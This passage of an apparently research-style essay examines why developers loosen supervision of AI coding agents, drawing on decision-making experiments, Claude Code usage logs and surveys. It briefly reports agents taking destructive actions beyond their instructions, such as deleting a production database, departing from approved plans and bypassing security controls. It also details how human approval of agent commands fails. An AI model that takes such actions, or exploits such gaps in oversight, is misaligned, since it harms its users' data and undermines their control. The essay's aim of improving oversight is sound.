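The losses differ even more. In the 2004 experiment, the possible loss of 32 points was worth 64 cents, about eleven times the cost of avoiding it. A catastrophic loss of 400 hours of work is 4,800 times as large as five minutes of supervision. Larger stakes may make people more careful. De Palma and colleagues cite evidence that people judge high-stakes gambles less optimistically than low-stakes ones. In one study that Wulff and colleagues review, participants who could win ten times as much drew 33 times instead of 11, and a gap of 13 percentage points remained. Those participants could draw again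 without risking a loss, but a developer who lets her agent run unwatched on a live system to learn more about its behavior risks a real loss each time.

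## Why people act on a few remembered outcomes

The developer with three catastrophes in 6,000 sessions has seen the true rate, so sampling error cannot explain why she might stop supervising her agent. The explanation psychologists have developed furthest is reliance on small samples, in which people base each choice on a few past outcomes even when they have experienced many more. On this account, she could still give catastrophes too little weight despite her long record, because she draws on only a little of it for each choice.

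### A model with five memories

The simplest version of the model has one adjustable number, k, which is the size of the sample. Each time a person has to choose, she does the following:

1. She recalls k past outcomes of each option at random.
2. She averages them.
3. She picks the option with the better average.

For the next choice she draws a fresh sample.

Suppose someone must choose between losing 3 points for sure and a 10% chance of losing 32, and she judges the gamble by the average of five remembered outcomes (k = 5). If none of the five is a loss, the average is zero and she gambles. If at least one is a loss, the average is −6.4 or lower and she takes the sure loss. All five are free of losses with probability 0.9^5, so she gambles about 59% of the time. This rate is the same after 4,000 rounds as after 400, because she still uses only five memories. Someone who averaged a long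 enough history would notice that the gamble loses an average of 3.2 points a round, which is worse than the sure loss, and would stop gambling.

Her samples are unbiased, since losses make up 10% of what she recalls across many choices, which matches their true rate. She errs because she only considers which average is better, and most samples don't include the rare loss.

Barron and Erev (2003), in *Small feedback-based decisions and their limited correspondence to description-based decisions*, studied repeated choices in which people learned only from the outcomes of their own earlier decisions. Barron and Yechiam (2009), in *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*, tabulate four of these choice problems. Participants chose between two unmarked buttons 400 times in each of the first two problems and 200 times in each of the others. The table compares how often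 they chose the risky button with the model's predictions for k = 5.

| Safe button | Risky button | The model picks the risky button if | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win 3 | 10% chance of winning 32 | At least one of five memories is a win | 41% | 28% |
| Lose 3 | 10% chance of losing 32 | None of the five is a loss | 59% | 60% |
| Win 9 | 90% chance of winning 10 | All five are wins | 59% | 56% |
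| Lose 9 | 90% chance of losing 10 | At least one of the five is not a loss | 41% | 37% |

The model predicts all four rates on the correct side of 50%, and three of them to within four points. In all four problems, people chose as if the rare outcome were rarer than it was. A general taste for risk could not explain these results, because people took more risk with losses than with gains in the first two problems and did the opposite in the last two.

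The prediction for the first problem is 13 points too high. Assuming a sample of three would fix that by lowering the prediction to 27%, but it would also predict 73% for the second and third problems, which is far too high. The model also treats gains and losses symmetrically, so its predictions for each matching pair add up to 100%. The observed rates add up to 88% and 93%, so people avoided the risky button more than the model predicts. Limited feedback may be part of the reason, since someone who gives up on the risky button after a run of zeros will not find out that it sometimes pays 32.

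Four numbers are also too few to single out one explanation. Blavatsky shows in *Note on "Small Feedback-based Decisions and Their Limited Correspondence to Description-based Decisions"* that another simple rule, based on comparing probabilities, fits the same data surprisingly well. Competitions to predict people's choices in new problems provide better evidence. Erev and Marx report in *Humans as intuitive classifiers* that models that assume people rely on small samples have won four of these competitions.

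### Remembering a one-in-2,000 catastrophe

If one unsupervised session in 2,000 ends in catastrophe, a random sample of five sessions contains no catastrophe 99.75% of the time, and a sample of 50 contains none about 97.5% of the time. The developer would have to recall almost 1,400 sessions to have an even chance of including a catastrophe. If she relied on five remembered sessions, she would leave the agent unsupervised in 399 decisions out of 400. In the other decision, she would remember a deleted database, estimate an average loss of 80 hours a session, and watch every command.

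Developers probably remember a deleted database better than an ordinary afternoon's work, so the assumption that they recall past outcomes at random is implausible. Mason, Ludvig and colleagues (2023) tested how much this matters in *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*. Students chose repeatedly between pictures of doors that won or lost points, and the analysis included 241 of them. In one group, the risky door lost 40 points 10% of the time, which was the worst outcome in the game, and the alternative was a sure loss of 4. In the other group, the risky door won 40 points 90% of the time and otherwise nothing, and the alternative was a sure win of 36. Winning nothing was the rare bad outcome for this group, but it was not the worst in the game. In the second half of the game, students chose the risky door 79% of the time when its rare outcome was the worst in the game and 91% of the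 time when it was not.

Extreme outcomes therefore reduced underweighting, but most of it remained. Mason and colleagues got the best match from a sample of three in which extreme outcomes were slightly more likely to come to mind. Without that adjustment, a sample of three would predict 73% in both groups, so the model captures the direction of the behaviour better than its size. "Extreme" in this game also meant only the worst number on offer, and losing 40 points is far less serious than losing a company's data.

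Remembering catastrophes more easily would not necessarily solve the problem. Even if a developer were a hundred times as likely to recall a catastrophic session as an ordinary one, a sample of five remembered sessions would still contain no catastrophe 78% of the time.

### Which memories come to mind

Random recall is a simplification. People may instead rely on their latest experiences, which are the easiest to remember. A developer who considered only her last five sessions would usually give too little weight to rare catastrophic actions, as would one who recalled five sessions at random. But she would be very cautious just after an accident and would relax once it was more than five sessions old.

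Erev and Marx describe data from 128 people who chose 100 times between a sure zero and a gamble with a rare, extreme outcome, and who saw the results of both options. A rare outcome influenced their choices least three rounds later and most 11 to 16 rounds later. This means that people were least cautious soon after a rare loss and most cautious many rounds later. Psychologists call this the wavy recency effect. It may not apply to developers. Plonsky and Erev (2017), in *Learning in settings with partial feedback and the wavy recency effect*, found that rare losses produce the effect when people see the results of both options, but not when they see only the result of the one they chose.

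Plonsky, Teodorescu and Erev (2015), in *Reliance on small samples, the wavy recency effect, and similarity-based learning*, explain the wave by similarity. They propose that people draw on past moments that resemble the present one, and that they judge resemblance partly by the sequence of outcomes just before each moment. Hochman and Erev (2013), in *The partial-reinforcement extinction effect and the contingent-sampling hypothesis*, got their best fit by assuming that people compare the last four outcomes. A rare loss makes the recent sequence unusual, so fewer earlier moments match it. In an example from Erev and Marx, a person in round 64 who compares the last three outcomes has about 44 matching moments if all three were normal, but fewer than five if one was a rare loss. With so few moments to draw on, she is more likely to underweight the loss just after it has happened.

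Relying on a few remembered outcomes is a poor way to learn about an unchanging gamble, but it can be very efficient when conditions change. Erev and Marx give the example of a button that pays −1, −1, −1, +2 in a repeating cycle. After 15 rounds its average is −0.4, so someone who used the whole record would choose a sure zero instead. Most people would press the button in round 16, because the last three outcomes were losses and each earlier run of three losses was followed by a win. They would be right to press it, even though they relied on only the three of their 15 experiences that came after such a run. Plonsky and colleagues showed that across many kinds of changing environments, people do better by using experiences that followed the same sequence of outcomes they have just seen than by using their latest experiences.

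Developers probably judge similarity more by the project and the kind of task than by a sequence of outcomes, though none of these experiments tested that. This habit would often help them, because the risk in the rebuilt incidents described earlier depended mostly on the project.

Defining similarity more narrowly leaves fewer cases to draw on, so a rare accident is less likely to be among them. Similarity is also a poor guide when developers can't see the dangerous feature, as at PocketOS, where memories of other staging work would have been reassuring.

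### A rival account based on the latest outcome

Spektor and Wulff (2021), in *Myopia drives reckless behavior in response to over-taxation*, argue that people need not store and sample many memories at all. In their model a person keeps one running value for each option and adjusts it after every outcome:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × latest outcome

The learning rate, α, is a number between 0 and 1. If α is 0.1, an outcome from ten rounds ago still has more than a third of its original influence. If α is 0.9, almost all the influence comes from the last one or two outcomes.

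Spektor and Wulff estimated learning rates for 246 online workers who had chosen among three keys for 100 rounds at a time. One key was fairly safe. The second usually paid more but lost 20 points in 3% of rounds, and the third lost 20 points in 6% of rounds. The learning rates fell into two clusters. About 64% of people had a low rate and gave weight to long experience. Another 32%, whom Spektor and Wulff call myopic, had a rate of at least 0.85. Right after an accident, the odds that a myopic person chose the safe key were 2.6 times as high as usual, but the effect was gone one round later. In the conditions where the risky keys were least worthwhile, myopic people averaged 3.1 accidents and the others 1.8.

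If this is right, underweighting is mainly a problem for a minority with very short memories. Erev, Cohen and Yakobi (2022) tested the claim on the same data in *On the descriptive value of the reliance on small-samples assumption*. They gave both models the same rule for occasional random choices, so the models differed only in their assumptions about how people valued the options. Because each participant had faced two or three versions of the task, the researchers could fit the models to a person's choices in some versions and predict that person's choices in another. The sampling model predicted better for 157 of the 246 people, or 64%.

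The running-value model also overstated how strongly people react to the latest payoff. Erev and colleagues measured how much more often people chose an option just after it had given the best payoff. The median difference was 16 percentage points. The sampling model produced about the same figure, while the running-value model produced 41. People also repeated their previous choice about 80% of the time, and this habit distorts the running-value model's estimates much more than the sampling model's.

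The sampling model is therefore the better general description, though the running-value model still predicted about a third of participants more accurately. Erev and colleagues also note that the assumption of random sampling fails when a pattern is easy to spot. Their best estimates of k, the sample size, for whole groups were 10 and 20, larger than the samples that fit the simpler experiments. This hardly changes the prediction for coding agents, because a sample of 20 sessions still misses a one-in-2,000 catastrophe 99% of the time.

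The two accounts differ more in what they predict after an accident. A myopic developer would go back to her old habits after one or two sessions without an accident, while a developer who samples from her whole past would still occasionally remember the accident and act cautiously long afterwards.

### Opposite errors from one process

Relying on small samples can make people too cautious as well as too reckless. In *Contradictory Deviations From Maximization*, Erev, Ert and colleagues (2023) identified six pairs of opposite errors, such as taking too much risk and taking too little, and produced both errors in each pair by changing only the payoffs. The assumption that people rely on small samples accounted for the direction of every error. In a preregistered test with 120 new tasks, models based on this assumption predicted choices much better than classical models, including prospect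 theory. Predictions got worse when the researchers treated sample size as a fixed trait of each person, so the number of experiences a person relies on seems to vary from task to task.

People who rely on small samples can seem indifferent to losses in one setting and afraid of them in another, as in an experiment that Erev and Marx describe. People chose 100 times among a sure zero, a gamble that won or lost 8, and a gamble that won or lost 4. In one version, the two gambles always moved in opposite directions, so in almost any small sample one of them had an average above zero. People chose the sure zero only 12% of the time. In the other version, both gambles won or lost together, with slightly favourable odds. The larger gamble looks best in a good sample and the sure zero looks best in a bad one, so the smaller gamble never looks best. People chose the smaller gamble 14% of the time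 and the sure zero about a third of the time, although the smaller gamble's average was above zero.

Relying on a few remembered outcomes can make developers trust an agent too little on some tasks and too much on others. Suppose that preparing a very hard bug for an agent takes 20 minutes, and that one attempt in 20 succeeds and saves ten hours. Trying is worthwhile, since it saves 30 minutes on average for every 20 spent. But five attempts will all fail 77% of the time, so a developer who relies on samples that small will usually not try. She may also leave the same agent unsupervised on routine work, because the few runs she remembers include no catastrophic action.

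### High estimates and risky choices

Barron and Yechiam found that people who act as if a disaster were rare say that it is not rare. They had 24 students choose 100 times between two options with the same average loss, a sure loss of 3 points and a 15% chance of losing 20. Everyone saw the results of both options, and the large loss occurred in exactly 15 of the 100 rounds. In the second half, the students also estimated the chance of the large loss in the next round.

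The students estimated, on average, that the loss occurred 27% of the time, though they had seen it about 16% of the time. If 27% had been correct, gambling would have lost them an average of 5.4 points a round, far more than the sure loss. Yet they gambled 80% of the time. Fifteen of the 24 students both overestimated how often the loss occurred and gambled as if it were rarer than it was.

After a loss, the students became more cautious even though they thought another loss was less likely. Barron and Yechiam found a similar pattern outside the laboratory when they questioned 85 Israeli students about a period of suicide bombings. One group reported being more careful on the day after a fatal attack than after a quiet day. The other group judged a new attack less likely on the day after a fatal one.

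Szollosi, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Simultaneous Underweighting and Overestimation of Rare Events*, repeated the task in three experiments with 412 people. They found the same averages but dispute that people contradict themselves. In the two larger experiments, 83% of participants tended to gamble less in rounds where they gave a higher estimate of the chance of a loss. Most seemed to believe that the losses followed a pattern and tried to guess when the next one was due.

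An invented case shows how this produces the paradox. In seven rounds out of ten, someone puts the chance of a loss at 5%, so she gambles. In the other three, she thinks a loss is due and puts the chance at 60%, so she plays safe. Her average estimate is 21.5%, which is too high, yet she gambles 70% of the time. People remembered the frequency of rare outcomes fairly well but did not use it. When Szollosi and colleagues asked them afterwards how many they had seen, the average answer was about 15, and the correct number was 18.

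A developer may similarly believe that agents delete databases fairly often and still think that today's task will not be one of those times, so asking her how likely a disaster is will not show how closely she supervises the agent. The question may also distort her answer. Erev and Marx report that merely mentioning a rare event makes people give it more weight. In one study they cite, people estimated a 15% chance that a defective fuel system was the reason a car would not start, but 23% when they saw a list of possible fuel-system faults. A survey about deleted databases reminds developers of a risk that an ordinary request to fix a bug does not bring to mind.

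Such surveys might still help a company identify which developers are more careful than others. In Barron and Yechiam's second experiment, people who gave higher estimates gambled less, with a correlation of −0.48 across 40 participants. But the company would have to look at developers' settings and at what they approve to learn whether they are careful enough.

### The hot stove effect

Everyone in these experiments on estimates kept learning about the gamble whether or not they chose it, but a developer who stops using an agent learns nothing more about it from her own work. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named the resulting bias the hot stove effect. *A Carnegie perspective on intermittent risk taking in entrepreneurship* traces the name to Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and never sat on one again, even a cold one.

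The bias arises because people are more likely to correct an overestimate of an option than an underestimate. Someone who overestimates an option keeps choosing it and corrects her estimate as she sees more outcomes, but if she underestimates it, she stops choosing it and learns nothing more about it. Denrell shows in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that this happens even when people only use the option less, because they still collect less evidence about it.

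If a thousand developers each run 60 unsupervised sessions in their first month, at the assumed catastrophe rate of one in 2,000, about 30 of them will have a catastrophe. Those 30 will have seen a rate of at least one in 60, more than 30 times the true rate. If they abandon the agent, they will never run the thousands of clean sessions that would correct their estimate, and some will have given up a tool that would have been worth using with closer supervision. Most of the other 970 will go on trusting the agent too much. Small samples and the hot stove effect can therefore lead developers in the same company to make opposite errors.

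The strength of the effect depends on how people learn. Simulations in *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias* produced the effect mainly when learners gave heavy weight to recent outcomes or nearly always took the option that looked best at the time. The paper also finds that following what others do can protect against the effect, which suggests that developers whose colleagues keep using an agent are less likely to abandon it for good. A developer who responds to an accident by going back to approving each action, rather than abandoning the agent, still sees what it proposes and can revise her opinion of it.

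People who cannot avoid the risky activity may soon recover their confidence. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) discusses a study of young drivers who had been in a severe collision. For at least two months afterward, they braked hard, turned sharply and accelerated rapidly less often. In the third month the risky driving increased again, though it stayed below its earlier level. Developers whose employers expect them to use an agent are in a similar position.

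Developers who stop using an agent may not notice when it later improves. *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* reports an experiment in which the payoffs changed during the task. Among people who saw only the results of their own choices, 67% of later choices were correct when an option had become worse, but only 44% when one had become better. The gap was smaller among people who saw the results of both options, at 64% against 52%, so lack of feedback was not the whole explanation. A developer who gave up on coding agents after an early accident may therefore be slow to return, even if she can see that newer ones work well for her colleagues.

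## How supervision of coding agents changes with use and after failures

If developers learn from experience as people do in laboratory studies, they will watch a coding agent less closely after many sessions without an accident, and more carefully for a while after one. Usage logs, surveys and experiments offer evidence on both predictions. Developers do supervise agents less closely as they use them more, but the reasons are harder to establish.

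### More auto-approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers people who began using Claude Code after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of their sessions. This share rose gradually with experience and passed 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.

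Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default at the time, so users had to turn on auto-approval themselves. The most experienced group were also unusually heavy users. Someone who signed up on the first possible day had to run about five sessions a day, including weekends, to reach 750 before the study appeared on 18 February 2026.

Six months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that a quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that bypasses permission checks. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that lets the agent run some shell commands without asking, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Nearly all of these users had written a very broad rule. Of all active command-line users, 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any program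 in a language such as Python. The second kind of rule offers little more protection than the first, since a Python program can also delete files.

Anthropic published these figures to promote a replacement for permission prompts, so it had a reason to choose numbers that make prompts look ineffective. The figures still show that many developers had loosened their controls before the default changed in August.

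### Why experienced users loosen control

None of these figures alone shows that developers underweight rare disasters, because several other processes could produce them.

Some of the rise may be sound learning, since a year of clean sessions can justify less supervision if the developer was unsure of the risk at first. Agents have also improved. Anthropic reports that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the most challenging tasks set by Anthropic staff doubled, while the average number of times staff stepped in fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But an agent can get much better at hard tasks without becoming less likely to delete a database.

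Many developers also say they consider how much damage an agent could do. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Of those 107, 70.1% said they adjust their oversight to the task's importance or risk, and 82.2% said they were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment. Anthropic's figure for bypassed checks doesn't separate sessions inside a container from sessions with access to live data.

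Anthropic's own explanation for the rise in both auto-approval and interruptions is that experienced users supervise differently. They stop approving each step and instead let the agent work, stepping in when something goes wrong. The averages are consistent with this, but only if people interrupt far more often under auto-approval. Suppose that the interruption rate depends only on whether auto-approval is on, and that sessions contain equally many turns either way. Users would then have to interrupt 1% of turns without auto-approval and 21% with it:

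new users: 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5%

experienced users: 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 21% = 9%

If the real contrast is smaller, something else must also be raising the interruption rate, such as developers taking on more ambitious tasks or getting better at spotting mistakes.

Interrupting an agent more often doesn't necessarily give more protection against catastrophe. Anthropic used Claude to classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In 32% of cases the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some of those corrections may have prevented damage, but stopping a dangerous action was not among the common reasons listed. Interrupting also works only if the user has time to react and is watching. The request that deleted PocketOS's data took nine seconds. Of the practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues, 40.2% said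 they sometimes let an agent work with little active monitoring.

Fatigue is another plausible cause. Among the practitioners, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 42.1% said they sometimes skip the agent's reasoning because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may therefore reflect tiredness or deadlines rather than a considered preference. In Anthropic's logs, users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of Claude's plans. The difference suggests that people think harder about plans, but it doesn't prove that they approve commands carelessly. Most commands are harmless, and a user may reject a safe plan because she prefers another approach.

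A tired reviewer may be right to turn off approval prompts. In an Anthropic experiment, 1,053 paid testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate, the developer in the earlier example would spend five minutes a session on supervision to avoid 1.6 minutes of expected loss. Even if she gave the catastrophe its full weight, she could conclude that approving commands by hand was a waste of time, though she would then have good reason to put the agent in a sandbox.

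The rise could occur without anyone changing their habits. Suppose that, of 1,000 new users, 200 always use auto-approval and 800 never do. If 60 of the 200 and 90 of the 800 stay long enough to reach 750 sessions, the share using auto-approval goes from 20% of new users to 40% of those who remain, because auto-approval users were more likely to stay. People who don't wait for prompts may well get through more sessions, and the hot stove effect suggests that some who have an early accident will leave. The reports that Salerno and colleagues collected suggest that at least some individuals change their habits, but we can't tell from them how much of Anthropic's trend this explains.

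Underweighting rare events may also contribute. The survey result closest to this is that 31.8% of practitioners pay less attention once an agent has performed reliably. Two interviewees said they did this after several good runs. A few good runs are some evidence that an agent can do a task, but almost no evidence about a one-in-2,000 catastrophe. The practitioners may have been thinking of ordinary mistakes, though, which are common enough for a few runs to be informative.

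Many of the same people were strict when asked about particular dangers. In the survey, 69.2% said they were less likely to let an agent delete files, and 56.1% said they would never give one administrator access. But the questions named each danger, so the answers may not predict what people approve in the middle of a task.

### Data that would separate the explanations

To determine how developers' supervision changes with use, researchers would need to follow the same people over time and record what their agents could access and which settings they chose. Averages for users at different levels of experience are not enough to answer this question.

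| Explanation | What detailed records would show if it were right |
|---|---|
| Sound learning | Users loosen control mainly on work where the agent has proved reliable, and tighten it after a change of model or project |
| A shift to watching | The people who stop approving each step start interrupting more, often before any damage occurs |
| Fatigue | Approvals become faster and less selective as prompts accumulate, and users become more careful again after a break |
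| Some users leaving | Each person's settings hardly change, but the mix of users does |
| Underweighting | Users who know the risk leave agents unwatched even where watching is worth the time |

Several of these explanations could be true at once, so experiments would help separate them. A vendor could test fatigue by randomly giving some new users fewer prompts for harmless actions. If those users were slower to switch to auto-approval, the number of prompts would be part of the cause.

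Underweighting is the hardest to test, because researchers would need to know the real risk, how much effort supervision takes and what it catches. A company could estimate the risk by rerunning past tasks in isolated copies of its systems, much as OpenAI did, and counting the catastrophic actions. It could then tell a random half of its developers the result. If those developers supervised more closely than the others, a lack of information would be part of the problem. If they could repeat the figure correctly but still left the agent alone where supervision was worthwhile, they would be underweighting the risk.

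### Developers who have lived through a failure

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied 73 frequent users of AI agents, 45% of whom worked in software engineering. Each rated five of 23 kinds of failure, such as an agent bypassing a security control or departing from an approved plan, after reading a short scenario for each. In 187 of the 365 ratings, the participant had experienced that kind of failure. In 114 the participant had not but could imagine it happening, and in 64 the participant thought it would not happen in their work.

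People who had been through a failure rated it 0.60 points less severe, on a five-point scale, than people who could only imagine it, after accounting for differences between participants and between kinds of failure. They were also 0.87 points more willing to delegate similar tasks again. Mittal and colleagues compare this pattern to the description-experience gap.

The comparison is weak because the two groups did not rate the same event. People with experience rated their own most recent case, while the others read a scenario and rated a hypothetical one. In one scenario, an agent departed from its plan and wiped an entire production database. Someone whose own agent had departed from its plan might instead have been remembering a few unwanted edits. One participant whose agent had exceeded its instructions, for instance, discarded the changes with git, repeated the fix by hand, and called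 the failure "slightly serious". In a laboratory study of the gap, by contrast, both groups face the same possible losses.

Severity is also different from the weight a person gives to a probability. A developer can think that losing a database would be terrible and still act as if it will never happen. In the severity ratings, people who thought a failure would not happen in their work scored it 0.84 points higher than people who had experienced it, so seeing a failure as unlikely did not make it seem mild.

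The difference may also come partly from how Mittal and colleagues recruited participants. They deliberately chose people who use agents often, which excluded anyone who had given up on agents after a disaster. The participants had probably suffered milder failures or recovered well from serious ones. They were also recalling events whose outcome they already knew. A failure that was alarming when it happened may seem minor in hindsight because the data turned out to be recoverable.

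Another explanation, which Mittal and colleagues suggest themselves, is that people who have been through a failure often know how to deal with it. These people more often proposed changing their instructions to the agent or checking its work by hand, while people who only imagined the failure more often proposed changing the agent's permissions. If experience teaches someone to undo a mistake in ten minutes, the mistake is less serious for her, and she is right to rate it lower. But a habit that is enough for small failures can still be inadequate for a larger one. Changes to instructions were the most common longer-term response, at 36% of the total, and written instructions did not protect PocketOS.

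When Mittal and colleagues first asked participants to recall a failure, only 36 of the 73 described a specific one, and their accounts covered 14 of the 23 kinds. When shown scenarios, participants recognised failures of all 23 kinds. Thirteen of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery or apology had experienced it, yet nobody had mentioned it unprompted. How often people recalled a kind of failure had no detectable relation to how many had experienced it. These results fit the earlier account of people acting on a few remembered outcomes, but failures that are easy to forget are probably mild, so the results are weak evidence about whether a developer would forget a deleted database.

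People may also keep using an agent after a bad failure because it benefits them. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, interviewed and observed 51 daily users of AI chatbots in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Even consequential errors did little to change the habits of people who felt that the chatbots made them more capable. One business owner relied on a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It failed ten hours before the meeting and she had to make the presentation herself, but she kept using it because she thought it had helped her so much elsewhere. Her decision looks more like weighing benefits against harms than failing to notice a risk. However, the study has the same bias towards people who kept using AI, and a chatbot that fails to write a presentation doesn't destroy anything.

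### When a near miss looks like proof of safety

Many dangerous actions by an agent do no lasting harm. Some of these are near misses, which could have caused serious harm but by chance did not. For example, an agent might try to delete a live database just after its credentials have expired, or wipe a folder that a colleague copied that morning. If a safeguard reliably blocks the deletion, luck plays little part, and the developer learns that the safeguard works.

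*How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) argues that organisations learn less from near misses than from obvious failures because they count near misses as successes. In one experiment, all participants saw the same data on past failures, but only some read an extra paragraph about near misses. Any difference between the groups would come from how people interpreted the near misses. Dillon and Tinsley distinguish the risk people feel from the risk they would calculate, and argue that a near miss can make a situation feel safer.

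The way people interpret a near miss can reverse the effect. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) tested this with decisions about evacuating before a hurricane, taking a cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. People who saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that did not occur took more risks and did less to protect themselves, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. The pattern held across levels of expertise.

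A little probability theory shows why a near miss should usually worry a developer. The risk of a catastrophe in a session is the product of two chances:

risk = chance of a dangerous action × chance that the action does serious harm

Suppose a developer's belief about how often an agent takes dangerous actions is equivalent to having seen 0.1 of them in 200 sessions. She has no idea how often such actions do serious harm, so she starts at 50%. She then runs 750 sessions, and in one of them the agent takes a dangerous action that happens to do no damage. By the method for beta distributions described earlier, she should now estimate the rate of dangerous actions at 1.1 in 950, which is eleven times the 0.1 in 950 she would have estimated after 750 uneventful sessions. Her estimate of the chance that such an action does serious harm should fall only from a half to a third. Her estimate of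 the overall risk should therefore be about seven times what it would have been after 750 uneventful sessions. A developer who looks only at the outcome counts this as another clean session and becomes more confident.

A harmless outcome can be reassuring if the developer already knows how often dangerous actions occur. If her agent has tried to delete files every week for a year, she learns little from another attempt about how often it will try again, and the lack of damage is some evidence that her systems can withstand it. That inference fails if she avoided damage each time only by luck.

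In *Close encounters*, Dillon writes that near misses probably change how dangerous the consequences seem, rather than how likely people think the event is. This explanation of the effect also bears on the ratings that Mittal and colleagues collected. If it is right, developers who have survived several failures might rate them as less severe and relax, without underweighting any probability. Their behavior would look like underweighting, but correcting their probability estimates might not help.

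Field evidence on near misses is mixed. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?*, a study of agricultural students in Ireland, cites some research in which farmers became more cautious after a close call and other research in which they then thought a severe injury was less likely. The difference may depend partly on the person. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* presents a questionnaire, developed with 298 people, that measures how readily someone interprets near misses as signs of vulnerability. The answers helped predict how people would respond to a near miss in a disaster scenario. Managers may matter too. According to Design World, researchers who studied anomalies on unmanned NASA missions from 1989 to 2010 found that the agency was better at recognising near misses when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of the project.

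### After a disaster

An experiment can show what people do immediately after a disaster without relying on their memory of it. *The day after the disaster* (Liang, Rakow and colleagues, 2022) pooled seven experiments in which 841 students chose where to live in a simulated world. In each of 400 rounds, a student picked a house in one of three villages. One village was safe. In the second, a disaster struck about once in 100 rounds and hit 90% of the houses. In the third, a disaster struck about once in ten rounds and hit 9% of the houses. A house in either risky village therefore had the same 0.9% chance of damage per round, and damage lost the student the same number of points. The screen displayed these risks throughout.

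After their first loss, 52% of students left the village with rare, large disasters, while 28% left the one with frequent, small ones. The scale of a disaster mattered even though it changed neither the student's own loss nor the chance of another loss. By analogy, a faulty update that made an agent delete files for most of its users at once might drive away more developers than the same number of deletions spread over a year. Liang and colleagues kept the student's own loss the same in both villages, so the experiment did not test whether a larger personal loss has a stronger effect.

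Many of the reactions did not make the students safer. Of those who left the village with large disasters, about two in five went to the other risky village instead of the safe one. In the village with small disasters, 35% of students who suffered a loss paid a small fee to move to another house in the same village, where the risk was the same. A developer who replaces one agent with another after an accident but gives the new one the same credentials may be making a similar mistake.

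Caution after a disaster was often temporary. Liang and colleagues analyzed the 261 students who suffered at least three disasters. After each disaster examined, about a fifth of these students moved to the safe village, but anyone who moved there had to return to a risky village before suffering another. These students had chosen risk unusually often, so they do not represent all participants. Missing information cannot explain their choices, because the odds were on the screen. For half of the rounds, the risky villages paid about 25% less on average than the safe one, yet participants as a whole still chose them 48% of the time. Curiosity or boredom may explain some of those choices, because the students were playing for a bonus of only about $2.50.

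Near misses made people slightly more careful in this experiment, contrary to the effect that Dillon and Tinsley describe. When a disaster hit neighbouring houses but spared the student's own, the share of students who moved rose by 14 percentage points in the village with large disasters and 8 points in the other, compared with 53 and 45 points after an actual loss. A disaster in a village they had not chosen produced no clear change. In a near miss, students saw damaged houses turn black all around their own, which makes it easy to think of the event as a disaster that almost happened and may explain the difference from the earlier research.

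The timing of a failure also affects trust. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025), 364 people playing either military operators or social media moderators reviewed 14 images with an AI classifier. For most participants, the classifier made one mistake, always a false alarm. The mistake was either severe or mild, and it came first, last or at a random point.

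Average trust afterwards was lowest when a severe error came last, at 2.72 out of 5, compared with 3.35 when a mild error came last. The classifier was right on 13 of 14 images in both cases, so people were not judging it on accuracy alone. Differences between pairs of conditions were statistically significant only in the military setting, where a mistake seemed more serious. The evidence that timing and severity reinforce each other weakened when the researchers left out people who had seen no error.

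Some participants who saw an error on the first image said the correct answers afterwards restored their confidence. Developers may similarly regain trust if an agent works well for several weeks after an accident. Those weeks are good evidence about common mistakes, but weak evidence of whether the risk of another catastrophe has fallen.

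## Why reviewers miss a rare dangerous command

After an accident, a developer may go back to reviewing each action before it runs and still approve the next dangerous one, because people are bad at noticing things they almost never see. This is a different problem from underweighting, since it can affect even a developer who takes the risk of catastrophe fully seriously and reads every prompt for that reason.

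### The prevalence effect

Airport screeners and radiologists look for things that are usually absent. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner tested whether rarity alone makes people miss them. Volunteers searched pictures somewhat like X-rayed luggage for a target object, with no time limit. According to Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, the volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that it also occurs among airport screeners and drivers.

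When targets are rare, people miss more of them. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found strong support for the explanation that people want stronger evidence before they report a rare target. They became much more reluctant to report targets, but their ability to tell targets from harmless objects did not reliably change. Professionals were no less affected than novices. Small studies tended to report larger effects, so publication bias may have inflated the average.

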